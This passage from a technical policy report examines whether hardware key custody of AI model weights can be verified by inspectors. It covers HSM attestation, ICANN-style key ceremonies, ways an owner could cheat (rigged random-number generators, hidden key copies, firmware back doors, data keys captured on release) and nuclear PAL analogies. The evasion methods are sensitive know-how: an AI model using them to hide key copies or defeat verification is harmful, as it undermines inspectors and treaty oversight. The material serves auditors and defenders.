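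The owner's staff choose what goes into the report. Fiset and colleagues expect an HSM to include only the requested items, because one device may hold keys for many unrelated customers. This is good for privacy, but it also lets an owner show an inspector one compliant key and omit the others. The inspector should write the request herself and reject any report that lacks something she requested.

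The inspector should also check who certified the attestation key. It is usually the manufacturer, but the draft allows an organisation to replace the manufacturer's certificate with its own when it installs the device. An inspector who accepted the owner's certificate would be relying on the owner's word that the HSM was genuine.

The FIPS entries give only the device's current mode, so the inspector also has to look up its certificate in NIST's database. Fiset and colleagues point out that a device may run in a mode consistent with level 3 even if it is certified only for level 2 or not at all. They also advise against relying on an HSM's clock to enforce expiry dates, because the clock drifts and some devices are switched off most of the time.

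Connecting the report to the key that protects the model is harder. For a key pair, the report can include the public key, which identifies the pair uniquely. An ordinary AES wrapping key has no public half, so the standard entries identify it only by a human-readable label. An owner could present a report on a key called "weights" and wrap the data key with a different key.

The draft omits any proof that the HSM can use the key, partly because making a key sign unfamiliar data could create new weaknesses. An inspector can get some proof by taking the wrapped data key from the model's files, having the HSM unwrap it with the reported key, and watching an accelerator start the model with the unwrapped key. If the owner used authenticated wrapping, trying to unwrap the data key with the wrong key would produce an error.

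### A witnessed key ceremony

A signed report covers what happened inside the HSM. To also show who was in the room and which commands they gave, organisations create and use their most important keys in a scripted meeting called a key ceremony. The best-known example protects the Internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. DNSSEC adds signatures to these translations, in a chain that leads up to one root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates Internet names, uses this key about four times a year at two guarded sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California.

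An ordinary ceremony goes roughly as follows.

1. ICANN publishes a script that lists each step and the commands to type. Participants sign in, and cameras record and stream the proceedings.
2. One member of staff opens a safe containing the HSMs and a laptop. Another opens a second safe, which contains the smart cards that activate the HSMs. The cards are in locked boxes, and each box needs a key belonging to a "crypto officer", a volunteer from the Internet community who doesn't work for ICANN.
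3. The participants compare the serial numbers on the tamper-evident bags with the numbers from the last ceremony.
4. The administrator starts the laptop, which has no hard disk, from a disc whose hash the participants can check. The laptop connects to the HSM and to no outside network.
5. At least three of the site's seven crypto officers supply their cards, and the HSM becomes active.
6. The HSM signs the keys that will sign the root of the domain name system for the next few months. Verisign, the company that maintains the root data, has prepared these keys, and the participants compare their hash with the one Verisign supplied.
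7. The administrator switches off the HSM, seals everything in new bags, reads out their numbers and returns them to the safes.

An internal witness records the time of each step and any departure from the script. ICANN then publishes the annotated script, the logs and the video. When ICANN needs a new root key, the script includes a command to generate one and steps to back it up.

A developer could use the same procedure to create a wrapping key, with inspectors among the card holders. It would also suit other rare events, such as making a backup or changing the rules for release, but it would be too slow for releasing data keys to accelerators many times a day. Even rare events can be delayed, as in February 2020, when a faulty safe lock postponed an ICANN ceremony by several days.

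The risk of detection also protects the root key, but it wouldn't protect a wrapping key. Anyone misusing a copy of the root key would have to send forged signatures to other people's computers, where somebody might notice them, whereas a copy of a wrapping key would let someone decrypt a model in private.

### What "non-exportable" leaves out

ICANN generated the first root key in Culpeper in June 2010. The following month, it loaded a copy into HSMs in El Segundo so that a fire at one site wouldn't destroy the key. The copy travelled in encrypted form, as ICANN had planned, so more than one HSM could hold the key even though nobody could export it in plaintext.

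"Non-exportable" usually means that the key can't leave the HSM unencrypted. Many HSMs have a separate backup function that encrypts even non-extractable keys so that another HSM from the same maker can restore them. Fiset and colleagues describe moving a "Non-Exportable" key between HSMs as a normal use of their format. The receiving device would check that the previous one had protected the key equally well. This keeps the key inside good hardware but doesn't limit how many devices have it.

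The original HSM's report might not reveal a backup either. The key would still be marked local and never-extractable, and the draft has no standard entry for the number of backups. The second HSM would mark the key as imported if it arrived through the ordinary import command, but a maker's own restore function may preserve the original attributes. The inspector would also have to know that the second HSM existed.

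Few owners would accept an HSM with no backup function. It would be more practical to create the backup during the witnessed ceremony and split the ability to open it among several parties. This accounts for the declared backup but can't rule out another made at a different time.

### The data key has to leave

Backups affect the wrapping key, but the accelerators need the data key, and evidence about the first says very little about the second.

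At start-up, the key server has the HSM unwrap the data key and re-encrypt it with the accelerator's temporary public key. Under the usual PKCS#11 rules, an HSM will do this only if the data key is extractable. A signed report on the data key would therefore show that the key can leave the HSM, as this design requires. The machine that originally encrypted the weights probably had the data key too.

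The HSM could avoid releasing the data key by decrypting the weights itself and encrypting them again for each accelerator. At an illustrative speed of 100 MB a second, this would take over five and a half hours for a two-terabyte model, and the HSM would have to repeat it at every restart.

An ordinary HSM also doesn't check whether a public key belongs to an attested accelerator. The key server checks the attestation and then sends the HSM the public key to use. An administrator who controls the key server could send their own public key instead, and the HSM would encrypt the data key so that they could decrypt it. The HSM would have worked correctly, and the report on the wrapping key would show no problem.

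As a partial remedy, PKCS#11 lets an administrator allow a key to leave the HSM only when encrypted under a key marked as trusted. But each accelerator creates a new temporary key at every start-up, so somebody would have to mark each one as trusted, and that person would then control which accelerators could receive the data key. Some HSMs can run a customer's own program, which could check the accelerator's attestation and encrypt the data key only if it passed. This is the better remedy for an inspector, provided she can audit the program and the owner can't replace it without her.

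### When certified devices failed

In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed a flaw called ROCA in RSA keys generated by Infineon chips. The chips had generated weak keys for about five years, and someone with only the public key could work out the private key at a practical cost for common key lengths. Products with the flaw had passed certification under FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products.

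An HSM's report that it had created a key and never released it could be accurate even if the HSM had this flaw and an attacker had computed the same key elsewhere. Infineon corrected its software, but existing keys stayed weak until their owners replaced them. Estonia, which had about 750,000 affected identity cards in use, suspended their certificates and moved the cards to a different type of key. This flaw would not have affected an AES wrapping key, because it isn't an RSA key pair.

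Researchers from Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency hardware wallets, presented an attack on a major maker's HSM at the 2019 Black Hat security conference. An attacker without valid credentials could take full control of the device remotely and retrieve all its secrets. The researchers could also install a firmware back door that survived a later firmware update. The maker released corrected firmware.

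The back door is the more worrying result for an inspector. Someone who altered an HSM before the fix might still control it afterwards, even if it reported the new version number. Altered firmware might also sign false statements about the HSM's keys, because the format by Fiset and colleagues relies on the HSM to report them accurately. If the owner has had an HSM for years, the inspector would do better to insist on a new one, delivered under her supervision, and a new key.

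An HSM's certificate covers particular hardware and firmware versions, so fixing a flaw can also leave the module uncertified. In 2020, NIST reported a significant backlog in validation and said it treated data protected by unvalidated cryptography as unprotected plaintext. An operator may have to choose between a certified version with a known vulnerability and a corrected version still awaiting approval. The corrected version is usually safer, but an agreement should specify in advance who decides.

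### An auditor's checklist

Records from the ceremony where the owner creates the key are hard to replace later, so an auditor should agree to this list beforehand.

| Document or observation | What to check |
|---|---|
| FIPS certificate and the maker's security policy | Level in each area, date, and exact hardware and firmware versions |
| Delivery records | Who has had the HSM since it left the factory |
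| The device itself | Serial number on the case matches the signed report; seals are intact |
| Signed report on the HSM | Contains the auditor's random number; certificate leads to the maker; debugging is off |
| Restart count | Matches the log since the last visit |
| Signed report on the wrapping key | Local, sensitive and never-extractable; permitted only to wrap and unwrap |
| List of every key in the HSM, made in the auditor's presence | No unexplained keys, especially ones that could wrap the same data key |
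| Ceremony script, annotated copy and full video | Every command matches the script; witnesses signed any changes |
| Backup register | Number and location of backups, who can open them, and which HSMs can restore them |
| Live start-up of the model | The reported key unwraps the data key in the model's own files |
| Record of how the owner encrypted the weights | Where the data key was, and how the owner erased it from that machine |
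| Release program and its policy | The program encrypts the data key only for attested accelerators; the owner can't change it alone |
| Logs from the HSM, key server and accelerators | Each unwrapping matches one approved release and one start-up |

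## Whether an inspector can rule out a second copy of the key

The auditor's checklist covers only keys that the owner has declared, but the inspector also has to consider undeclared copies. Key custody appealed to her because she couldn't search everywhere for hidden files. A key is far smaller than those files, so a hidden copy of it would be even harder to find.

### Why a key is easier to hide than a model

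A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1 TB. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, about 31 billion times less. The key can also be written as 24 words from a list of 2,048. Each word encodes 11 bits, for a total of 264, and the eight extra bits are used to detect copying mistakes. Someone could memorise the words in an evening and take the key past guards without carrying a physical copy.

Some defences for model weights work only because the files are so large. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes one such defence, which limits outbound traffic from the computers that hold the company's weights. At ten kilobytes a second, copying out a 500 GB model would take 19 months, but copying out a key would take three milliseconds. Even a hidden channel that carried one bit an hour would leak the whole key in 11 days.

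An inspector gains almost nothing by searching for a hidden copy of a key, because she is so unlikely to find it. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the owner has hidden a copy of the model on a disk, and her search would find such a disk half the time. If she finds nothing, her estimate should fall to about 18%. If she also thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden key, but her search would find one only 1% of the time, then finding nothing should lower that estimate only to 29.8%.

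Published versions of this objection are hard to find, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* supplies its main premise. The paper argues for governing AI through chips because chips are physical, whereas people can easily copy data and algorithms and share them around the world. The objection applies this premise to keys, which are just as easy to copy.

An inspector cannot tell from a key how many copies of it exist. Arms inspectors have usually had something to measure. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, they used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one with an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that weights and code give no comparable outward sign of how a model will behave.

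Locking the model makes a hidden key more useful, because the owner may store the encrypted file in many places and the inspector has agreed to stop counting the copies. Anyone with the 32-byte key can decrypt any copy they can reach.

### Evidence about a key's birth

A defender of key custody can accept all of this and reply that the inspector should watch the key being created instead of searching for copies later. She couldn't watch a model being trained over months on thousands of machines, but a key is generated in a fraction of a second inside one device, and she can be in the room. If only one copy existed at the start and none has been made since, there is no second copy.

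Several published designs rely on this idea, including one from Pattern Labs and Anthropic in which a TEE generates the keys. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers keys that the party under inspection can't read or overwrite, at least not without leaving evidence of tampering.

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a purpose-built device, the secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside one tamper-resistant boundary. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few commands. The paper suggests that such hardware could help states make verifiable commitments to each other about where and how they use a model. It expects a complete module to take several years to develop, and leaves open who should generate and hold the keys. It notes that with today's TEEs, the hardware vendor manages the keys by default.

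*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes the bolder claim that anti-cloning guarantees in TEEs "prevent covert model replication". These guarantees can stop someone from duplicating a protected program along with its saved secrets, but they have no effect on a copy of the weights that was never inside the TEE.

### Four ways to cheat

Published tests of how an owner might fake the generation of a model's key are also hard to find, so the argument has to start from how the devices that hold keys work.

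The owner could tamper with the module's random-number generator. A crude version would make only 40 of the key's 256 bits random, leaving about a trillion possible keys. At a billion guesses a second, the owner could try them all on its own computers in 18 minutes. The inspector might notice, because a module with so few possible keys sometimes repeats one. If she asked for a million test keys, she would have about a 37% chance of seeing a repeat.

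A more careful owner would have the module keep a counter and encrypt each new value with a secret number that the owner also knows. The keys would look random to anyone without the secret number and pass every statistical test, but the owner could compute the same keys at home. As with the flawed Infineon chips, the module's signed report would still be accurate. The component the owner has to alter can also be tiny. Ansari describes a design for chip off-switches in which each random-number generator has about 70 transistors, on a chip that may have 80 billion.

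The owner could also rig the module in advance. The module might present a previously loaded key as new, or generate a new key and later leak it a few bits at a time in messages that look random. As with a TEE's program, whoever builds the module's firmware could add such a leak.

To make rigging harder, the inspector could have the owner deliver 20 identical modules, then pick one at random to use and take the others apart. If the owner had rigged one of them, she would have a 5% chance of picking it. This wouldn't help if the manufacturer had rigged all 20 in a way she couldn't detect. Scher and Thiergart raise this problem for data centres that rival states would share, where any company in the chip supply chain might have planted a back door. They mention open-source processors as a precedent for hardware that everyone can examine, but say these are far slower than the best AI chips.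 A module that only handles keys doesn't need to be fast, so an open design is more realistic for it than for an AI chip.

The owner may also have copied the data key before the ceremony, since the ceremony may create only the wrapping key and the data key may be months older. In *Tessera*, for example, the developer generates the data key for each model and so could easily keep a copy. This is harmless if the aim is to protect the developer. But if the developer is the suspect, the earlier copy can still decrypt the weights, even after the data key is wrapped in a new key created in front of witnesses.

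Finally, the owner could capture the data key after the key server releases it, and even a perfect record of the ceremony would not show this. If 1,250 servers each restart once a month, the key server sends out the data key 15,000 times a year. An owner that runs those servers needs to capture it only once, and the TEE.fail attack took about 15 minutes.

### Generating the key jointly

Two rival parties can protect themselves against a rigged generator by each supplying a random number, so that each has to trust only its own. The module combines the two numbers into a key that has a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match. With four-bit numbers, if the owner supplies 0110 and the inspector supplies 1011, the key is 1101. The owner knows only its own number, so to the owner all 16 possible keys are equally likely. The inspector can't predict the key either, which protects a government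 that fears inspectors might steal its model.

Each side should first publish a hash of its number. Otherwise, an owner that learned the inspector's number could choose its own number to produce any key it liked.

The module might also use a key that the owner already knows instead of one derived from both numbers. To detect this, the two sides could run the procedure 100 times with fresh numbers, and the module would publish a hash of each key. The inspector would then choose one key at random to keep. Both sides would reveal their numbers for the other 99, recompute those keys and compare the hashes. If the module had substituted a known key in one round, there would be a 1% chance that the inspector had chosen that round and the substitution went undetected.

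| Trick | Would joint generation stop it? | What the inspector would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable random numbers | Yes, if her number was secret and random | Proof that the module used her number |
| A key loaded in advance | Yes, because it couldn't include a number she chose that day | The same proof |
| A module that leaks the key later | No | A module she trusts, and control over what leaves it |
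| A data key saved before the ceremony | Only if the data key is jointly generated too, and no copy of the weights exists under an older key | Evidence from the first time anyone encrypted the weights |
| A data key captured after release | No | Accelerators that can withstand their own operator |

Joint generation is therefore worth doing, and it takes little effort. It guards against cheating when the key is created, the stage an inspector can already watch most closely. It doesn't prevent somebody from copying the key later, because even an unpredictable key is a short number.

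Replacing an old data key is harder than the table might suggest, because somebody has to decrypt the weights and encrypt them again under a new, jointly generated key. Unless this happens inside hardware that the owner can't read, the owner gets another chance to copy the plaintext. The file encrypted under the old key also remains.

### An owner that doesn't need the key

Even if an inspector could prove that only one copy of the key existed, she would know only who could decrypt one particular file. An owner with an unencrypted copy of the weights can run the model without any key, and owners have many opportunities to keep such a copy during training and testing.

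An owner worried about thieves finding its hidden plaintext could encrypt the weights twice before the ceremony, once with the declared key and once with a private one, then show the inspector the first file and hide the second. The two files would look unrelated. If she found the second, she would see a terabyte of apparently random data, which the owner could call an encrypted backup of its payroll records, and its hash would match nothing on her list. To rule out such a file, she would have to go back to searching disks, so she would lose the benefit of the 31-billion-fold reduction in what she has to watch.

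Engineers who erase disks face a simpler version of this problem. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), a draft of the American standard, defines sanitization as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort". One method, cryptographic erase, destroys the key and leaves the encrypted data in place. According to BitRaser's *NIST 800 88 R2 Media Sanitization Guidelines*, a vendor's summary, this works only if all the sensitive data on the device was encrypted. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-88*, a summary of the previous version, gives stricter conditions. The device must have encrypted the data from the first write, or somebody must have rewritten all of it in encrypted form. The owner must also destroy every copy of the key, including backups and copies in escrow or in an HSM.

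These rules are for an owner who has the device and wants the data gone. An inspector would need the same conditions to hold for every disk the owner has ever used, and the owner might be trying to deceive the inspector.

### Looking for use instead of copies

A hidden copy of the key is useful to the owner only when it is used to run the model. The forum post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* observes that a cheat who has to stay hidden fails if caught even once, so a verifier can combine several detection methods and rely on random sampling. Copying a key is a single act that may have happened before the inspector arrived, but running a secret model goes on for months or years, which gives her another chance to detect it each day.

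Suppose an inspector's checks have a 2% chance each month of catching an undeclared server that is running the model. Over five years, that adds up to about a 70% chance. The checks work equally well whether the owner used a hidden key, old plaintext or a second encrypted file. The post warns that a cheat may explain away a failed hash check as a malfunction, but a room full of undeclared accelerators would be harder to explain.

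People may also notice a second copy or its use. Scher and Thiergart rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. They suggest holding interviews in neutral places, offering asylum to whistleblowers, and building reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. One person can copy a key without telling anyone. Secretly running the model for hundreds of officials would be much harder to hide, but one server with a few trusted users might escape notice for years.

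### The verdict for each adversary

Key custody is well worth having as a defense against theft. The owner can focus its closest protection on a few devices instead of terabytes of weights in many places, and it has no reason to hide extra copies of the key from itself. *AI Security Priorities* expects hardware custody to make theft and misuse substantially harder, but not to solve the problem completely. The key's small size also helps a thief, because traffic limits can't protect it as they do plaintext weights.

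The owner has the same advantage over a dishonest host when it creates the key, because the host isn't present. The risk begins when the key reaches the host's machines. From then on, key custody protects the model only as long as those machines can resist attack by someone with physical access to them.

Key custody helps against an owner that wants to break its promise only if the weights were locked from the start of training. No unencrypted copy of the weights would then ever have existed outside the protected hardware, so the evidence about how the key was created would cover the weights too.

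As an invented example, if there is a 30% chance that the owner kept plaintext and an independent 5% chance that it has a hidden key, the chance of at least one is 33.5%. A perfect key ceremony and flawless accelerators would remove the hidden-key risk, but the total would fall only to 30%. If locking from the first step had cut the chance of surviving plaintext to 2%, the total would be 6.9%, and the same precautions would lower it to 2%.

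The secure weight module wouldn't meet this condition by itself. Its proposed accelerator could run models but not train them, so an inspector would still need to know where the weights had been before the owner loaded them.

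## What permissive action links on nuclear weapons show

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code held elsewhere. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting PALs to weapons it kept on its allies' bases. It wanted others to hold the weapons without being able to use them, much as the owner of a locked model wants a host to hold the weights.

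### American weapons on allied bases

Around 1960, an American inspection team visited air bases in Germany and Turkey, where allied pilots sat ready in aircraft loaded with working American nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. At the German base, the sentry said he would shoot a pilot who tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

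On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands in Europe, including those held by American forces. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962) contains the order and the advice behind it, a memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

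1. Stop a single psychotic individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or a battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

He thought existing safeguards already met the first aim, at least partly. The fourth aim was not achievable until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

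Wiesner also gave Kennedy five options. The cheapest cost $2.9 million and covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert. Kennedy chose the broadest, which would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

The computer scientist Steven Bellovin argues in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that PALs were meant to deal with the physical capture of weapons and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. Congress worried about unstable allies, and the Soviet Union feared German access to nuclear weapons. These concerns explain why the programme began in Europe, but Wiesner's third aim and Kennedy's decision to lock American-held weapons suggest that the White House also wanted to restrain its own troops.

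By the Cuban missile crisis that October, some weapons had locks, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had none. Kennedy therefore had the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without explicit presidential permission.

### Locks that count wrong guesses

The first PALs on bombs and longer-range missiles were simple electromechanical switches that accepted a preset number. Where the switch wouldn't fit, a mechanical combination lock covered the socket for a plug needed to arm the weapon. Some of these locks had four-digit combinations that two people could split, so that each knew only half.

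A thief with enough time can try every code or look for a way to bypass the lock. Later PALs countered guessing by disabling the weapon after too many wrong codes. Engineers also made the locks harder to bypass by moving them from accessible circuitry to deep inside the weapon and adding a protective skin that would ruin the weapon if someone broke through it.

Stein and Feaver (1987), in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, trace this approach to 1961 work at the Livermore weapons laboratory, which had shown by 1964 that it was feasible. A disabled weapon had to go back to the factory for reassembly. Stein and Feaver also report a belief that, without the code, even someone with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate a weapon fitted with one of the newer PALs.

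That belief is hard to check because the designs are secret. In a 2004 talk, Bellovin said only that PALs "supposedly" can't be bypassed. Outside researchers can buy a server and attack its TEE, as Chuang and colleagues did, but they can't get a warhead to test. The lack of a published break is therefore weaker evidence that PALs are secure than it would be for a commercial chip.

PAL codes can be very short because the weapon limits wrong attempts. If a weapon with a six-digit code allowed ten guesses (a hypothetical limit), a thief would have a one-in-100,000 chance of guessing it. The most advanced PALs in public accounts use 12 digits, which gives a trillion possible codes, about as many as the 40-bit keys that protected DVDs. A computer can try that many in minutes if nothing limits its guesses. A thief who has copied an encrypted model can guess without limit on their own computers,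 so the data key has to be far longer.

Installing the better locks took much longer than Wiesner's schedule suggested. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the American defence secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no PALs. According to Stein and Feaver, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1981 still relied on the mechanical locks that Wiesner had proposed as an interim measure.

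### Commanders who feared the lock

The American military resisted PALs for years because a lock meant to stop a thief might also stop an authorised crew from using the weapon during a war. Wiesner replied that the devices were too simple to make the weapons less reliable. He accepted that a weapon wouldn't work if its code never arrived, but said headquarters could always release the code to the American officer guarding the weapon. This would restore the weapon's earlier readiness but remove most of the lock's protection.

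Commanders eventually saw an advantage in PALs. They wanted nuclear weapons close to the West German border, where Soviet-led forces might overrun them early in a war. With locks, commanders could spread the weapons out during a crisis and still control their use.

Similarly, a developer that trusts the lock on its weights might put its model in many more places. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of a theft that yields usable weights, and locking reduces this to 0.2%. If the developer then expands from five sites to 25, the expected number of such thefts stays the same.

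### The Minuteman zeros

Bruce Blair was a launch officer for US silo-based Minuteman missiles in the early 1970s. In a 2004 essay, preserved in the blog post *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013), he claimed that the Strategic Air Command (SAC) had set the missiles' locks to all zeros to bypass the safeguard. As part of the launch checklist, crews had to check that nobody had accidentally dialled in any other digit. In Blair's view, SAC worried far less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock interfering with an authorised one.

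The Air Force told the House Armed Services Committee that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied with Air Force documents. A 1973 manual gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches, and its launch checklist has a crew member turn the enabling switch without first entering a code. A checklist from March 1978 adds a step for entering an unlock code. According to its official history for 1977, SAC made this change so that one member of the two-person crew could sleep on duty. It removed the enabling code from the launch centres, and crews would receive the code only with an order to launch.

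These documents are strong evidence that crews already had the code they needed before the change. They are slightly less conclusive about the zeros, because the manual describes "normal conditions". The evidence that the switches stayed at zero during a launch is Blair's testimony and the absence of any step for changing them. The Air Force's denial could be accurate if it did not count a permanent row of zeros as a code, but that would be a very generous reading.

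Bellovin adds that the Minuteman locks weren't PALs. A PAL is inside the weapon's tamper-resistant barrier, whereas the Minuteman system controlled the missile that carried the weapon, so someone who removed the warhead would leave the lock behind. A password on an AI company's online service has the same limitation, because a thief who copies the plaintext weights never has to enter it.

The launch lock worked even with a code of zeros. An inspector who examined a launch centre in 1973 would have found a real lock that required the correct code, but she would have learned nothing about safety unless she also asked who knew the code. CyberLink made a choice similar to using zeros when it sent disc keys to PCs that attestation had marked as outdated. Even Congress, which has authority over the Air Force, received an answer in 2014 that left out the 1977 change.

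According to Air Force Global Strike Command, Minuteman crews now need codes from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command to enable and launch the missiles, and the crews must also cast a "launch vote".

### Britain's reliance on procedure

Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines and does not use PALs. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who was responsible for policy on the country's nuclear command system, attributes this in *United Kingdom* to Britain's "last resort" policy. An enemy might destroy the government and its communications before the prime minister could send an order. If launching required a code from London, the submarines could not fire their missiles after such an attack. Each submarine therefore carries a sealed letter with the prime minister's instructions for that situation, and everything the crew needs to launch.

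Britain relies on people and procedures instead of permissive action links (PALs). Two authorised operators handle a firing message at every stage after it leaves the prime minister, and the crew must authenticate it. In 2007, the Ministry of Defence said PAL-type safeguards were "not relevant" to Trident, its submarine-launched missile, because key members of the 150-person crew must work together to launch it, according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007).

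On a submarine, procedure may be an adequate substitute for a lock, because a rogue captain would need the help of many trained people who could refuse. It is a weaker substitute for protecting model weights, which a rogue administrator can copy alone unless the system requires several people to approve every export.

Britain's reason for avoiding PALs does apply to AI. A government that wanted a model to keep working after losing contact with the key server would have to store the key with the machines. Anyone who captured the machines would also have the key, protected only by the hardware. If the government kept the key only on the server, an enemy could disable the model by cutting the connection.

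A code held abroad would also give the foreign holder a veto. UK Defence Journal's *Britain has full operational control over Trident* cites the absence of PALs to argue that Britain can launch its American-made missiles without American permission. A state that ran a locked model using another country's key server would need that country's permission.

### From weapons to weights

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies the precedent to AI, but to training runs rather than finished weights. It discusses modifying chips so that they start a job only when every required party has signed it cryptographically, an idea it calls speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. It cites PALs as evidence that governments already accept such controls for other dangerous technology, and argues that involving several parties reduces the risk of error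 or malice and makes decisions more accountable.

Permissive action links (PALs) show that a government can build a coded lock into a dangerous machine and operate it for decades. But the people who share a PAL code usually work for the same government, so PALs are much weaker evidence that several governments, which may want different things, could control a lock jointly.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests developing models that run only on specific hardware, so that leaked weights would be hard to use elsewhere. This is closer to the original purpose of PALs, but the lock protects only the encrypted file, not a plaintext copy. The table shows how the comparison with PALs changes when the locked item can be copied.

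| Event | Nuclear weapon with a modern PAL | Hardware-locked weights |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes it | The owner has one weapon fewer and can notice | The owner still has the file and may notice nothing |
| The thief guesses the code | The weapon disables itself after too many attempts | Nothing limits guesses at a copied file, so the key must be long |
| Somebody tampers with the lock | The weapon may become useless | One accelerator may erase its key, but other copies survive |
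| The owner changes the code | The old code stops working | The old key still opens old copies of the file |
| The owner adds the lock late | The weapon is locked from then on | Earlier plaintext copies still work |
| The owner authorises use | The weapon can explode once | The model can run indefinitely, and a compromised machine can leak it |

In both cases, the lock separates possession from use, and it works best against a host or thief who never had the code, such as an allied air force with the bomb already on its aircraft or a cloud company with the encrypted weights already on its disks. But unlike a bomb, a model can be copied before it is locked. Kennedy could order locks for weapons that had been in Europe for years and still gain control of them, whereas a developer that locks a model a year after training it gains no control over copies people made in the meantime.

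A PAL also protects a weapon mainly before anyone has permission to use it. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorises any nuclear use, and an unauthorised launch becomes more likely after a first limited strike. Model weights have a similar limit, because the key server releases the data key before the model starts, and from then on the weights depend on the accelerator's own defences. Unlike a wartime order, releasing the key is routine and happens every time a machine restarts.

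### The state that held the codes

PALs restrained allied pilots, American officers in the field and anyone who captured a weapon, but not the US government itself. The president could have any of the weapons unlocked, and the government could build more without locks, just as a developer can train a second model on ordinary chips.

A treaty would need someone other than the owner to hold the key, as in the model locking that Al Ramiah and colleagues adopted. To constrain the developer as well, they recommend combining the lock with limits on training or usage-based licences. Permissive action links offer no example of a government giving a rival a veto over its arsenal.

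The United States offered details of PAL designs to other nuclear powers. It first approached the Soviet Union in 1971, but the Soviets weren't interested at the time. The United States could safely help a rival in this way because a PAL protects a government's weapons from its own rogue officers and from thieves without reducing what the government can do with them. Rival states could have the same reason to share designs for locking weights, since each would be safer if criminals couldn't steal the other's models. They would still need other ways to find out what each government was doing with its own models.

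## Sharing the keys among several states

If one party holds a model's key, the others have to trust it, whether it is the owner, a rival government or a treaty organisation. Threshold custody divides the key among several holders so that a set number of them must act together to use it. The cryptography is decades old and works well. Most of the difficulties concern what the holders can still control once a machine has the key, and what happens when they stop cooperating.

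### Splitting a number into shares

In 1979 Adi Shamir published the usual method for splitting a key. Suppose the key is the number 6, and any two of three states should be able to recover it. A dealer who knows the key picks a random multiplier, say 4, and gives state number x the share 6 + 4x. The results wrap round at 11, as hours wrap round at 12, so the shares 10, 14 and 18 become 10, 3 and 7.

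These shares are points on a straight line, and the key is the line's height at x = 0. Two points fix the line, so two shares are enough to recover the key. States 1 and 3 add seven times state 1's share to five times state 3's, which gives 7 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 105. Dividing 105 by 11 leaves a remainder of 6, which is the key. State 1 learns nothing about the key from its own share, because each of the 11 possible keys has exactly one multiplier that would have produced a share of 10.

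To require three holders instead of two, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In a real scheme, the numbers wrap around at a prime larger than any 256-bit key. Each share is then about as long as the key, so it is just as easy to copy or lose.

The dealer could keep the whole key, but the states can create a shared key without a dealer. Each state picks a random number, splits it into one share for every state, and adds up the shares it receives. That total is its share of the key. The key is the sum of all the random numbers, which nobody has ever calculated.

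### Decrypting without assembling the key

If the holders combine their shares to recover the key, the machine that combines them has the whole key, and whoever controls that machine can then use it without the holders. Threshold decryption avoids this by letting each holder use its share without revealing it.

The states first create a public key whose matching private key exists only as shares. The owner encrypts the data key with the public key. In one common version, the owner multiplies the data key by a number called a mask and stores a hint that can be used with the private key to regenerate the mask.

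With the shares above, suppose the hint is 8 and these new calculations wrap round at 23. State 1 raises the hint to the power of its share and gets 8^10 = 3. State 3 does the same and gets 8^7 = 12. Anyone can then combine the two results using the same seven and five as before, which gives 3^7 × 12^5 = 13. Someone who knew the private key, 6, would get the same answer from 8^6. The states have found the mask without anyone calculating the private key, and they can use the same shares for the next request.

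For a locked model, each state would check the accelerator's attestation itself, then encrypt its partial result with the accelerator's temporary public key. The data key would appear only inside the attested machine. An attacker who bribed one state's administrator would get only one partial result. But if every state accepts the same manufacturer's certificates, a signing key stolen from one CPU could fool all of them.

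Holders who together have enough shares can also decrypt the model without the others being able to tell. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a similar problem with AI chips whose built-in rules change only when several states sign an update. They suggest keeping each state's signing key in a trusted processor that numbers everything it signs, so that the state can't secretly approve two conflicting updates. A module that holds a share of a model's key could likewise be built to use that share only for requests recorded in a log that all the holders can read.

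### Approving a release and controlling what follows

Threshold custody divides the power to release the data key, but it doesn't divide control over the model afterwards.

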